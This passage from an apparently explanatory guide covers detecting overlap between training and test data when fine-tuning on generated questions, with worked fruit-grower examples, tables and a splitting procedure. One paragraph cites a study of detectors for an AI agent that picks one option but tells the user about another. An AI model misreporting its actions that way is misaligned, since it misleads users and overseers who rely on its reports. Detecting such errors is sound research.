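| All combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

No single method removed more than about 6.5% of the duplicates, and all of them together left 89% of the CodeForces duplicates and over 99% of the MBPP ones. Such filters probably remove a larger share of duplicates from raw data than they did in this test, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered for overlap and may have removed the easiest cases. The duplicates were also unusually hard to detect from their text. In a sample the researchers classified, 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs described different problems that the same algorithm solves.

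Reworded factual questions often stay much closer to the original wording. About four in five of the paraphrase pairs that Lewis and colleagues examined differed by only one or two words. Three-word shingles might catch many of these, but a 13-word rule would miss most of them because the questions are so short. The filters in the table are therefore a poor choice for generated questions, though for a somewhat different reason than for programming problems.

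### Copying the nearest answer

A team can also measure how many test questions can be answered by copying from the training set. For each test question, a nearest-neighbour model finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. The model uses no other information, so a high score shows that many of the test answers are in the training set and easy to find.

Lewis and colleagues tried this with TF-IDF and with embeddings. The table shows the percentage of test questions that each method answered correctly, and the percentage for BART, a language model they fine-tuned on the same training questions.

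| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, with TF-IDF | 22.2 | 23.5 | 19.4 |
| Copying, with embeddings | 26.7 | 28.9 | 26.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 26.7 | 27.4 |

Copying the answer of the most similar training question, found using embeddings, matched or beat BART on two of the three datasets. On Natural Questions, the TF-IDF version correctly answered 56.8% of the test questions that had a paraphrase in the training set, 4.1% of those that shared only an answer with a training question, and 0.0% of those that shared neither. The last figure must be zero because the method can only give answers that appear in the training set.

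The fruit-growing team could run this test in minutes, before fine-tuning. If copying scored 40% on its random split and 3% on a split by article, recall would clearly be raising scores on the random split. The team should also measure the score from always giving the most common answer, since copying can succeed by luck when many questions have the same answer, such as "yes" or "October".

A low copying score is weaker evidence. The nearest training question may have a different answer even if another question about the same article reveals the right one, as with the Conference pears. A language model can also combine what it learned from several questions, which copying cannot do.

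### Scores by similarity

After testing the model, the team can group test questions by their similarity to the closest training question and score each group separately. Elangovan and colleagues did this and found that scores generally rose with similarity.

Test questions can also be grouped by whether their template occurs in training, which requires no similarity score. *Phantom Merge* (2026) examined detectors for a reporting error in which an AI agent picks one option but tells the user about another. Of 274 test claims, 181 used a quotation template that also occurred in training. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.972 on these and 0.950 on the other 93. The two weaker detectors also had lower AUROCs on those 93, by 0.02 and 0.03. These drops are small and, with so few claims, could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that the detectors depended heavily on familiar templates.

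A large drop would be harder to interpret, because questions that resemble nothing in training may be about unusual things and therefore more difficult, as with Gupta's purchase descriptions. Scoring the base model on the same groups helps to separate the effect of difficulty from that of overlap. If the base model also does worse on the unfamiliar questions, some of the drop comes from difficulty, but if only the fine-tuned model does worse, overlap is the more likely cause.

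### Setting a threshold

Every similarity measure needs a threshold, and the right one depends on the text, the measure and the definition of overlap. Published thresholds range from 0.6 to 0.95. Yang and colleagues note that a threshold that is too high misses duplicates, while one that is too low flags unrelated text. A team can measure how often each error occurs only by having people check a sample of pairs.

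*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), on automated fact-checking, uses a threshold of 0.6, chosen after people had evaluated 180 randomly selected claims. Lewis and colleagues relied on annotators instead of a threshold to find the paraphrases. Two people annotated a sample of 100 and agreed 93% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

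The sample should include pairs from well below the proposed threshold. Suppose the fruit-growing team checks 50 pairs from each band of cosine similarity and finds 40 duplicate pairs above 0.8, 15 between 0.6 and 0.8, and 2 between 0.4 and 0.6. If the lowest band contains 20,000 pairs, a rate of 2 in 50 implies about 800 duplicates. If the team had checked only the pairs that its software flagged, it would have found the false alarms but not these duplicates.

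### Reports that find no overlap

Researchers sometimes take the absence of long shared n-grams as evidence that a model has generalised. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found no shared sequences of ten or more words between its training data and two safety benchmarks, and suggested that its results "reflect generalization rather than memorization". *CHIMERA* (2026) found practically no shared 8-grams or 13-grams between its generated questions and two science and reasoning benchmarks, and concluded that contamination was unlikely to explain its gains.

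Both conclusions may be right, since the benchmarks and the training data came from different sources. But the absence of long shared sequences shows only that nobody copied long stretches of text. Yang and colleagues had a model reword the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, until an n-gram check no longer flagged them. When they trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the reworded questions, its score on the originals rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. This was a deliberate worst case, with a reworded copy of every test question and 16 passes through the data. But generators also reword the same fact without anyone intending it, so questions from one corpus can pass an n-gram check and still overlap heavily.

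An average can also hide overlap. *CHIMERA* took the highest Jaccard similarity between each training question and any test question, then averaged these values over the training questions. Suppose 100 of the growers' 500 test questions each had one exact copy among the 4,500 training questions, and there was no other overlap. The average would be only 0.02, although a fifth of the test questions were also in the training set. The share of test questions with a match is more informative.

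*Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) came closer to a full comparison, using four measures to compare 110 test questions with both the 174 generated training questions and the subtitles of the training videos. It reported the highest similarity for each test question, and none reached 0.8. The researchers concluded only that this ruled out "trivial lexical leakage", and noted that the two sets covered the same topics. However, some of the comparisons with subtitles could hardly have produced a high score. If a stretch of subtitles has five times as many distinct words as a question, their Jaccard similarity cannot exceed 0.2.

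### An order for the checks

For a test that should predict performance on new documents, a team can run the checks in this order:

1. Count the test questions whose source document, or family of documents, also supplied training questions. If there are many, stop and split the data again, because the later checks cannot make this split sound.
2. Normalise the text and search for repeated questions, answers and pairs.
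3. Measure the containment of each test document in the training documents, using short shingles. Read the matches to separate shared facts from boilerplate.
4. Run a nearest-neighbour model on the test questions, and compare it with always giving the most common answer.
5. Use embeddings to find the 20 or so closest training questions for each test question, and have a language model judge whether any of them gives away the answer.
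6. Have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, including pairs that it rejected and pairs with low similarity.
7. After fine-tuning, score the base model and the fine-tuned model on test questions with and without a close match in training.

If the team moves questions or documents between the training and test sets, it should repeat the first five checks, since Kocur's second measurement still found a held-out document with 90% of its shingles in the training data. It should also run these checks on the validation set. The team should finish the checks and removals before looking at the fine-tuned model's test score, so that the score cannot influence which questions the team removes.

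## When should test questions come from the training documents?

So far, the fruit-growing team has wanted to predict how well its model will answer growers' questions about the whole subject, so questions about the training articles are the wrong test. Suppose the publisher of the 500 articles wants a chatbot that answers readers' questions about those articles. Questions about other articles would not measure how well the chatbot does this, because it could answer every question about the 500 articles correctly and still fail one about a rootstock described only in another magazine.

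Researchers call this kind of training "knowledge injection" because it is meant to teach a model the contents of particular documents. The table shows what overlap between training and test data is acceptable for each of four claims.

| Claim | What the test should ask about | Overlap allowed | Overlap not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the contents of these documents | Facts in the training documents | The documents and their facts | Training questions that ask for the same thing as a test question |
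| Training on a document's text is enough for the model to answer questions about it | Documents that were in the training data only as text | The text of the test documents | Any training question about the test documents |
| The model can combine facts from these documents | Conclusions that need two or more facts | Each fact by itself | The conclusion, or a question that has the same answer |
| The model can answer questions about new documents of this kind | New documents | The subject, and the style of question if users will ask in that style | The test documents, other versions of them, and documents that report the same facts |

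For the first claim, the training data must contain the fact that answers a test question, or the model could not have learned it. But the training data should not contain the test question itself, even reworded. For example, a model trained on one of the two questions about grafting tape can answer the other by recalling the question-answer pair. If the model is trained on the article's sentence about the tape instead, either question can test whether it learned that fact.

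Readers will also ask about facts that no training question covered. Suppose the training questions cover 40% of the facts in the articles, and the model correctly answers 90% of questions about those facts but only 10% of questions about the rest. If readers ask about every fact equally often, the model will answer 42% of their questions correctly, but it would score 90% on a test made of reworded training questions.

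If a team trains its model only on question-answer pairs, those pairs are the only source it gives the model for the facts in the articles. Once the team removes reworded training questions from the test, most of the remaining questions may be about facts the model never trained on. The model would then score low, and the score would be accurate, since the pairs cover only part of the articles. The team can fix this by also training on the text of the articles or on rewritten versions of it.

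### Training questions about only half the documents

A strict way to keep test questions out of training is to train on the text of every document but on questions about only half of them, then test on questions about the other half. Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) did this with synthetic biographies. The model learned the text of the biographies with over 99% accuracy and answered the training questions about half of the people, but it answered almost no questions about the others. Testing it on reworded training questions could have hidden this failure.

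Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that accuracy depended on the form of the training text. Models correctly answered 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people when trained on one biography per person, and 96.6% when trained on several versions of each biography with varied wording and sentence order. Mixing the questions into the training text from the start raised accuracy above 85% even with one biography per person. The paper compares this to "study to pass the test", because the model first learns the facts from the questions.

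The publisher's team could use the same design by training on all 500 articles and on questions about 250 of them. Testing on questions about the other 250 would show whether the model can answer questions about an article after training only on its text. This test would not measure how the model handles new articles, since it trained on all 500.

### Reworded and broader questions

Many researchers instead write several kinds of test question about each fact. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) collected 126 facts about 2024 events, such as the Olympic Games and the US presidential election. They fine-tuned models on the facts in four formats: answering questions, filling in blanks, translating sentences from French, and converting text to JSON, a structured data format.

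They then tested the models on two sets of questions. The "direct" questions reworded the training questions, sharing no words with them except essential names. The "generic" questions required applying a fact in a wider context. The researchers paid people to write these, then chose and refined one per fact. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for five models.

| Training format | Direct questions | Broader questions |
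|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 53.0 | 24.4 |
| Filling in blanks | 34.4 | 15.4 |
| Text to JSON | 20.2 | 15.6 |
| Translation | 16.4 | 12.2 |

These averages come from the paper's results for each model. The paper's text gives a lower average of 48% for models trained on questions, which does not match those results.

Jan and colleagues conclude that models retain more from tasks that require understanding, such as answering questions. But the models trained on questions had an advantage on the direct test, because they had practised a version of every question in it and the models trained on translation had not. Their lead over the translation-trained models shrinks from 37 points on the direct test to 12 on the broader questions. For one of the five models, training on filling in blanks worked slightly better than training on answering questions.

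The broader questions are also harder, so the drop is not due to leakage alone. When all the scores are low, the formats also have less room to differ. Still, a team that saw only the direct results would greatly overestimate the advantage of training on questions.

Another option is to ask about a different part of the same fact. *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 12,290 facts from Wikipedia's "Did you know" section. One is that Kanye West first wrote the chorus of "Gold Digger" from a woman's point of view. The direct question and its paraphrase both ask for the name of the song. A third question asks whose point of view the chorus was first written from. The hardest version describes West without naming him, so the model must combine the new fact with information from its earlier training.

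The table compares two of their models by the percentage of answers that contained the correct text. Flan-T5 learned the facts by filling in gaps, using the words on both sides of each gap. Llama 3.2, which predicts text from left to right like most current language models, learned the facts from generated questions.

| Type of question | Flan-T5, 770 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
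|---|---|---|
| Direct | 46.1 | 16.9 |
| Paraphrase | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| Another part of the fact | 25.6 | 29.8 |
| Combined with earlier knowledge | 3.9 | 1.6 |

The researchers conclude that models that use the text on both sides memorise facts much better. The direct questions and paraphrases support this, but Llama did better when the question asked about another part of the fact. That result is also hard to interpret, because the generator had turned each fact into "all possible forms of questions" for Llama's training set and may have written close matches for many test questions. The researchers would have to remove those matches and retrain Llama to find out whether they explain its better score.

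### Questions that combine facts

A model can answer questions about two facts separately without being able to combine them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on questions about single biomedical or academic facts. The training questions included which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The test question was which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo.

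The six models correctly answered at least 97% of the training questions but only 5% to 18% of the chained questions. They correctly answered 77% to 98% of a second type of combined question, such as which protein carries both of two drugs. However, that protein was already the answer to both of the relevant training questions, so a model could repeat a memorised answer without combining anything. A test of the third claim in the first table should exclude such questions.

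A model can learn the facts and still score low on chained questions. Dai and colleagues copied models' internal representation of the first item in a question from one layer of the network to another. This added no new information, but with the best choice of layers, the models answered 2.2 to 6.2 times as many chained questions correctly. They had evidently stored many facts that they were not using. The publisher's team should therefore report separate scores for single facts and for combinations, since an average would not show which one is the problem.

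### Who should write the test questions?

Human-written test questions at least avoid the generator's own tendencies. *SPA* used human-written questions on 200 Wikipedia passages. The generator had no access to these questions when it wrote the training text. The model's closed-book score rose from 31.3% before training to 91.3% after training on 3,200 generated texts per passage. The original model scored 91.4% when given the passage, so for these questions, training helped almost as much as providing the passage.

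Human-written test questions can still match generated training questions, especially when the generator writes thousands of texts about a single passage. A comparison in the study suggests that such matches had little effect on the result. The model scored 89.6% when trained only on generated question-answer pairs and 86.9% when trained only on rephrased passages, so it needed few, if any, practice questions to do well.

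Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, got a different result when one model wrote both the training and the test questions. They trained Llama 2 on 117 news articles and tested it on 468 questions that GPT-4o had written about the articles. For extra training text, a generator rewrote each article in three prose styles and as question-answer pairs. The researchers worried that these pairs might resemble the test questions, which they call "indirect contamination", so they compared training on all four kinds of text with training on the three prose styles alone.

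Leaving out the question-answer pairs lowered the score a lot when GPT-4o had written the training text, but less when Llama 2 had. Llama 2's text gave a lower score than GPT-4o's with the pairs included, but a higher one without them. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have written similar questions for training and testing.

Other explanations are possible. GPT-4o may write more useful practice questions, and practice with any questions of this kind may help a model answer questions about what it has learned. Removing all the pairs removes the leakage but also this legitimate benefit. A more precise experiment would remove only the training questions that a judge matched to a test question and replace them with other questions about the same articles.

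Using different models to write the training and test questions avoids some shared patterns, but it does not guarantee different questions. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) trained a separate model on each of 40 documents, half of them language-processing papers from the QASPER dataset and half biomedical articles. Qwen3-235B wrote the training questions, and GPT-5.4 wrote about 100 test questions per document, using a few human-written questions as examples of style.

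Each document had between 616 and 1,286 training pairs. The researchers removed similar questions within each set but do not describe comparing the training questions with the test questions. With around a thousand training questions about one paper, many test questions probably cover the same information as the training questions Qwen3 generated. The test may therefore measure recall of the training pairs more than the researchers intended. This matters less for their main purpose, comparing training methods, because every method used the same training questions.

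They also tested the models on 62 human-written questions about the QASPER papers. For Llama 3.1, their own method scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the generated questions (0.558 vs. 0.485) but lower on the human-written ones (0.453 vs. 0.471). These are F1 scores, which measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. With so few questions, the reversal could easily be due to chance, and the researchers report that most differences on this set are not significant. A human-written set this small can reveal a large problem with the generated questions, but it cannot rank methods whose scores are close.

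### Checking that the answers were new to the model

A test of what a model learned from certain documents needs questions that the model could not answer before it trained on those documents. Researchers can check this by testing the model before fine-tuning, both closed-book and open-book. In Cho and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 had an F1 of 0.148 on the generated QASPER questions without the paper and 0.764 with it, so it did not already know most of the answers but could find them in the paper. These scores don't show whether the training set contains the same questions, because the model had not yet trained on that set.

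The human-written biomedical questions failed this check. The untrained Llama scored 0.392 without the article and 0.487 with it, on a measure that gives partial credit when the right answer is ranked below first. The article raised the score so little that the questions could hardly show whether training on it had worked.

The same check can select individual questions. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a model answers each question with and without the document, and a judge marks both answers against a list of criteria. A question passes if the answer with the document meets at least 60% of the criteria, the answer without it meets at most 30%, and the difference is at least 40 percentage points. This rule rejected 32.5% of the generated samples. The paper uses it to choose training data, but a team could apply it to test questions too.

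Researchers can also choose facts that a model is unlikely to know:

- Abonizio and colleagues used news from after their model's training data ended.
- *AutoDataBench* (2026) goes further and teaches later facts to a model whose original training text was all published before 1931.
- *KItCAT* (2026) includes documents about 24 fictitious companies.
- In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues gave models a list of 64 random codes, which no amount of earlier knowledge could help them guess.

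The publisher's articles are about real fruit, so its team has to rely on the closed-book and open-book check. A question about the yield of a particular trial orchard would probably pass the check, but one about which bacterium causes fire blight would probably fail.

### Questions about documents left out of training

Even when the facts are new, a higher score after training does not prove that the model learned them. In *FictionalQA*, the gains on invented events that the model had trained on and on those it had not were almost equal. The remedy is to leave some documents out of training and ask questions about them as a control. If *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the scores on the trained documents before and after training, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the same scores on the control documents, then:

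*gain from the documents' contents* = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) − (*c*₁ − *c*₀)

Suppose the publisher's team leaves 50 articles out of training, and the model's score rises from 30% to 75% on questions about the other 450 articles and from 30% to 42% on questions about the 50. Learning the specific contents of the 450 articles accounts for 33 of the 45 points gained on them. The other 12 points come from learning things that help on any article, such as that English apples usually ripen in September or October.

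The subtraction removes some real learning if the control documents contain facts that are also in the training documents, which may have happened in *FictionalQA*. The two sets can also share answers. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026) trained a model on 50 invented facts and kept another 50 as controls, with no subject in both sets. The trained facts had 25 different answers and the controls had 27, with 16 in common. A model could therefore get some control questions right by guessing an answer it had practised. This makes the control more useful, because the same kind of guess can also raise the score on the trained facts.

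### Is every test on training documents contaminated?

Some readers may object that a test on training documents is contaminated however carefully the team words the questions. The model saw the answers in training, so a high score may show only that it memorized some sentences. Prompts that reuse the training wording can increase this risk. In *Writability and the Pathway*, the main test prompt was the beginning of a training sentence, which the model only had to complete. The paper also tested the same facts with a question form that was not in the training data.

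But the publisher wants to know what the model gained from these documents, and a separate corpus cannot measure that. When Cho and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on the QASPER papers with their best method, its F1 on questions about those papers rose from 0.148 to 0.558, while its average score on six general benchmarks unrelated to the papers fell from 0.517 to 0.415. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores would conclude that the training had done nothing but harm. The general benchmarks are still worth running because they reveal damage that questions about the papers would miss.

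For the publisher's chatbot, the reply is stronger than the objection, as long as the team removes reworded training questions and uses control articles. The objection holds for any wider use of the score. The 91.3% in *SPA* is good evidence, but only about the 200 passages tested. If the publisher adds 100 articles next year, the team will have to train on them and write new test questions before making the same claim about them.

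## How should one corpus be divided when there is no second one?

The team that wants to serve growers in general has only its 500 articles, so it must take its test documents from them. A grouped split can make the test much more independent of the training data than a question-level split can. Most of the work is deciding which articles belong together, and the team should do this before the generator writes any questions.

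### From links to groups

1. Record where everything came from. Each document needs an identifier, an author, a publisher, a date and a note of any earlier version. Each chunk, and later each question, needs the identifiers of all the documents behind it.
2. Link two documents if they share near-duplicate text, if one is a version of the other, or if both contain a fact or entity that the questions are likely to be about.
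3. Put documents in the same group if a path of links joins them. In graph theory, such groups are called connected components.
4. Assign whole groups at random to training, validation or test.
5. Generate questions, and any paraphrases of them, separately on each side.
6. Run the overlap checks again. If two groups on different sides overlap, put both on the same side and repeat the checks.

In pseudocode:

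```
for each pair of documents (a, b):
    if near_duplicate(a, b) or same_history(a, b) or same_key_fact(a, b):
        link a and b

groups = connected_components(documents, links)
assign each group at random to train, validation or test

repeat:
    for each group that is new to its side:
        generate its questions and reword them
    find groups on different sides that overlap
    put both groups of each overlapping pair on one side
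until no groups overlap
```

It is much easier to record the source of each text when a dataset is built than to work it out later. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) used a dataset that mixed original posts with texts derived from them, with no record of which came from which. The researchers matched each derived text to the most similar original and kept the resulting families together when dividing the data. They acknowledge that some matches may be wrong where several originals are nearly identical.

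Shared facts are the hardest links between articles to find, because the questions haven't been written yet and the team doesn't know which facts will matter. The team can have a model list the main facts and entities in each article, then look for articles whose lists overlap. The five magazine reports on one pear rootstock would all list its name and height.

Dividing the documents before generating questions, and giving the generator documents from only one set at a time, prevents any question from drawing on more than one set. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) uses ObliQA, a set of questions generated from 40 rulebooks of a financial centre in Abu Dhabi. The published training, validation and test sets shared rulebooks, so the researchers divided the rulebooks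 again, with 32 for training, 6 for validation and 2 for testing. But the questions already existed, and some drew on passages from several rulebooks, so they had to discard 989 pairs of questions and passages because the passages were now in different sets.

Splitting the documents before generating questions also keeps paraphrases on the same side of the split. *ECPO* (2026), on ranking candidates using evidence from documents, fixes the document split first and creates altered training examples only from training documents. A team that rewords existing items has to keep all versions of each item on the same side, as *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) did with four paraphrases of each research idea. The examples in the generator's prompt should also come from the same side as the items being generated.

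The final checks should include comparisons that the team did not use to form the groups. In *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept all questions about one image together, along with some altered copies of the image that they identified by perceptual hash, a code that changes little when an image is slightly edited. They then checked that no image or hash appeared in both sets. This confirms that they assigned the groups correctly, but it would miss any related images that their hashes did not match. Deußer and colleagues grouped by document and then compared the questions themselves. They found no matches with exact or fuzzy matching. They read the 139 pairs flagged by embeddings and kept them because they concerned different obligations in similar wording. After generating synthetic patents for training, Yousefiramandi and Cooney ran their near-duplicate filter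 again to compare these with the real test patents.

### Eight documents and four links

Suppose a small corpus contains these documents:

| Document | Content |
|---|---|
| A | A 2019 guide to storing pears |
| B | The 2023 edition of that guide |
| C | A report on a new pear rootstock |
| D | A newsletter with an item on the same rootstock and a list of autumn jobs |
| E | A leaflet that reprints the list of autumn jobs |
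| F | An article on a trial of sprays against apple scab |
| G | An interview about the same trial |
| H | An article on thinning plums |

The links are A–B (versions of one guide), C–D (the same announcement), D–E (near-duplicate text) and F–G (the same trial). They give four groups: {A, B}, {C, D, E}, {F, G} and {H}. C and E are not directly linked, but each must be on the same side of the split as D, so all three stay together.

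If the random assignment puts {A, B} and {C, D, E} in the training set, {H] in the validation set and {F, G} in the test set, then ten questions per document give 50 training, 10 validation and 20 test questions. If the team had ignored the links and picked two test documents at random, it would have separated linked documents in 26 of the 28 possible cases, all except {A, B} and {F, G}.

Suppose the final checks find that B and H both advise picking fruit in the cool of the morning, and that the generator has written a question about this from each. The team could link B and H and move H to training, but that would leave no validation set. For one shared tip, it makes more sense to delete H's question or even to keep it. Growers will ask about common advice, and new articles will repeat it, so a test without it would be harder than real use. The team should base links on facts that come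 from a particular source, such as the result of a trial, rather than on advice found in every manual.

### When links merge most of the corpus

Document D joined two unrelated documents. In a large corpus, many documents like D can link most of the collection into a single group.

A simple model shows how few links this takes. Suppose links fall at random between documents, with an average of *c* links per document. Once *c* exceeds 1, one group contains a large share *S* of a large corpus, where:

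*S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*)

With 500 articles and 375 links, *c* is 1.5 and the largest group holds about 58% of the articles. With 500 links it holds about 80%, even though only one pair in 250 is linked. Real links tend to cluster, which often keeps the largest group smaller than this. But a rule that wrongly links one pair in 250 would also put most of the articles in one group, and if the corpus doubles at the same error rate, *c* doubles too.

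As a corpus grows, a rule that links similar items can join most of them into one group. This has happened in chemistry, where researchers who train models to identify molecules link any two whose structures differ by less than a fixed amount, then keep each linked group on one side of the split. They set that amount when the library had about 29,000 molecules. Oga, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Mass*, applied the same rule to 227,690 molecules and found 95.5% of them in one group, leaving at most 4.5% for testing. The remaining molecules were also unrepresentative. A molecule outside the large group was heavier than one inside it 88% of the time, because a fixed limit on structural changes is a stricter test of similarity for a large molecule. A rule that links articles sharing any three facts would have the opposite bias, because long articles state more facts and would merge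 first, leaving mostly short ones for the test.

Text corpora can collapse in the same way when a team combines two reasonable rules for linking passages. In *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, Zheng and Xu (2026) linked passages with nearly the same text, then those from the same document, then applied both rules together. The table shows the share of passages in the largest group for the two corpora that collapsed and one that did not.

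| Corpus | Same text | Same document | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial, on government services | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| MyFixit, repair guides | 0.2% | 0.1% | 41.6% |
| WIQA, descriptions of processes | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

In three other corpora, the largest group held between 10% and 14% under the combined rule. Zheng and Xu knew beforehand that MyFixit would collapse, so the rate of two in six doesn't show how common the problem is. The fruit-growing team still has reason to expect it, because if every article ends with the same advice, a rule that links articles sharing any sentence would put all 500 in one group.

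The team can make the criteria for linking articles stricter by removing boilerplate before comparing them, or by requiring a longer stretch of shared text or a more specific shared fact. Some real overlap will then remain between the training and test sets, so the team should measure and report it.

**Dropping documents.** If the team drops D from the eight-document corpus, C and E can go to different sides. In a larger corpus, the team can pick test articles at random and discard every other article with a direct link to one of them. Longer chains then do no harm, since no training article has a link to a test article. In the example with 500 articles and 500 random links, the team would discard about 82 of the 450 articles outside a test set of 50, and the test would remain a random sample of the corpus. Yousefiramandi and Cooney similarly removed from training any patent that shared a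 family identifier with a validation or test patent. This method leaves a smaller training set, with fewer documents on the subjects of the test.

**Splitting by date.** The team can divide even the largest group of linked articles by date. Some newer articles will still repeat older ones, as when a 2025 article reprints one from 2019, so the team should drop those newer articles.

### How recent projects chose their groups

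*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) groups questions by shared facts. The benchmark tests whether a model keeps a correct answer when a software tool returns a wrong one. Its questions come from ToolHop, a dataset of chains in which each question depends on an earlier answer. The paper links questions with nearly identical wording, such as those asking for the time zones of different counties, and questions about the same family or story when the answer to one is the main subject of another. Of 605 factual questions, 412 belonged to a group of two or more, and these groups included questions from different ToolHop chains. Two annotators decided 58 unclear cases.

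After removing 30 unsuitable questions, they divided the rest into halves of 287 and 288, keeping chains and groups of related questions whole. They trained a model on each half and tested it on the other, so every question was used to test a model that had not trained on related questions. This method suits a small corpus, though each model trains on only half the data.

An earlier version of their split compared only question identifiers, and its training set shared 184 questions with the new evaluation set. When the researchers retrained with the grouped split, one method's improvement in keeping correct answers fell from 24 percentage points to 5.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Leakage probably explains some of the drop, but the benchmark had also changed in other ways. The score of a 70-billion-parameter model that they had not fine-tuned also fell, from 83.7% to 21.3%, between versions.

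In *CMT-RAG*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) grouped generated conversations by the titles of their supporting documents and by their bridge entities, the intermediate answers that connect two facts. For example, fire blight is the bridge entity in "Which bacterium causes the disease that blackens quince blossom?" Splitting by conversation would not have been enough, because the researchers built different conversations from the same facts. Their audit of the short conversations found no source question or exact question-answer pair in both the training and development sets. Three pairs of questions had a Jaccard similarity above 0.82, but they shared a template rather than an answer. Counting shared supporting documents, which the audit as described doesn't do, would have tested the grouping more directly.

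Dividing a corpus by group can also fail when the groups overlap. *SciLENS* (2026) starts from 30,000 clusters of scientific papers, each found by following citations from one paper to the next, and divides the clusters between training and test before generating any questions. A scientific paper can belong to clusters on both sides, so questions about it can still appear in both training and test, although *SciLENS* describes leakage as impossible by construction. Merging all clusters that share a paper would prevent this, but the citations are so dense that merging might put nearly all the papers in one group.

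Even sound groups can produce an unbalanced test set when there are few of them. Deußer and colleagues' 3,116 test questions come from only two rulebooks. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), on reading the layout of forms, keeps each template on one side of the split and has 11 templates in its test set. Education and student services account for 8% of its training templates but 27% of its test templates. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026), on detecting plagiarism, reduces the problem by sorting groups by their mix of positive and negative examples, then drawing a fifth of each kind of group for testing. It also repeats the split with 20 random seeds, which shows how much the result depends on which groups are drawn.

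### Splitting by date or topic

Each way of dividing the articles answers a different question:

| Split | What the team holds out | What the score predicts |
|---|---|---|
| By question | Random questions | Results on more questions about the training articles |
| By group | Random groups of related articles | Results on further articles from the same sources and period |
| By date | The newest articles | Results on articles published later |
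| By topic | Every article on pears, for example | Results on a fruit that the training articles did not cover |

Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) show in *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* how much the choice can matter. They trained a model to estimate the severity of a person's post-traumatic stress, on a scale from 1 to 5, from the transcript of a daily video diary. The data came from 20 people. The table compares the model's average error with the error from always predicting the training average.

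| Test set | Model | Training average |
|---|---|---|
| Random diary entries | 0.520 | 0.660 |
| People not in the training set | 0.757 | 0.619 |
| Later days for the same people | 0.455 | 0.598 |

The sizes of the training and test sets were the same in all three splits. The model was useful for people it had already trained on, but worse than no model for new people. The random split hid this failure. The split by date gave the lowest error of the three, so a later test set is not always harder.

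Scores can drift in either direction over time. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found that two GPT-5.6 models did better on questions about more recent news but worse at predicting the citations of more recent papers. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. A team that splits by date should therefore test on its newest articles. Sometimes the date makes little difference. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to classify newspaper articles about economic policy. The model's F1 was 77.2 when it was trained on articles up to 2005 and tested on articles from 2006–2012, and 77.5 with a random split.

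Splitting a corpus by publication date may not keep the test articles out of the base model's pretraining data. *AssayBench* (2026) trains on biological experiments published before 2021, validates on those from 2021 and tests on later ones. Pretraining data probably includes much of this literature, so *AssayBench* adds 19 experiments published after September 2025.

A topic split is the right choice only if users will ask about topics missing from the training data. If growers will mostly ask about apples, pears and plums, and the corpus covers all three, holding out every pear article makes the test harder than answering growers' actual questions. A topic split also does not remove all overlap, since fire blight attacks both apples and pears and the articles on each may cite the same trial.

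### The debate over random splits

Researchers in language processing argued about random splits before generated questions were common. In 2019 Kyle Gorman and Steven Bedrick showed that the ranking of several grammar-tagging programs changed when they replaced the customary test set with random ones, and recommended random splits. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits make models look too good. They tested models on random splits, on adversarial splits, in which the test set is chosen to be as different as possible from the training set, and on new samples of similar text.

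On all seven tasks, models scored better under the random split than on the new sample. Under the adversarial split, they scored better than on the new sample on four tasks and worse on the other three. In detecting swapped words, a model made 81% fewer errors than guessing would under the random split and 71% fewer under the adversarial split, but only 45% fewer on new books. In predicting emojis, the model did worse than guessing under the adversarial split but slightly better than guessing on new tweets. So adversarial splits do not reliably overstate error, even though they are designed to find the worst case.

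Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, came to the defence of random splits. Their task was to divide words into meaningful parts, such as "avocado" and "s", in 19 languages. They set some words aside as new data, divided the rest in both ways, and compared the scores. These are the average F1 scores for the best of their four models:

| New words | Split | Score on the split's own test set | Score on new words |
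|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | Random | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chosen at random | Adversarial | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| As different as possible | Random | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| As different as possible | Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.59 |

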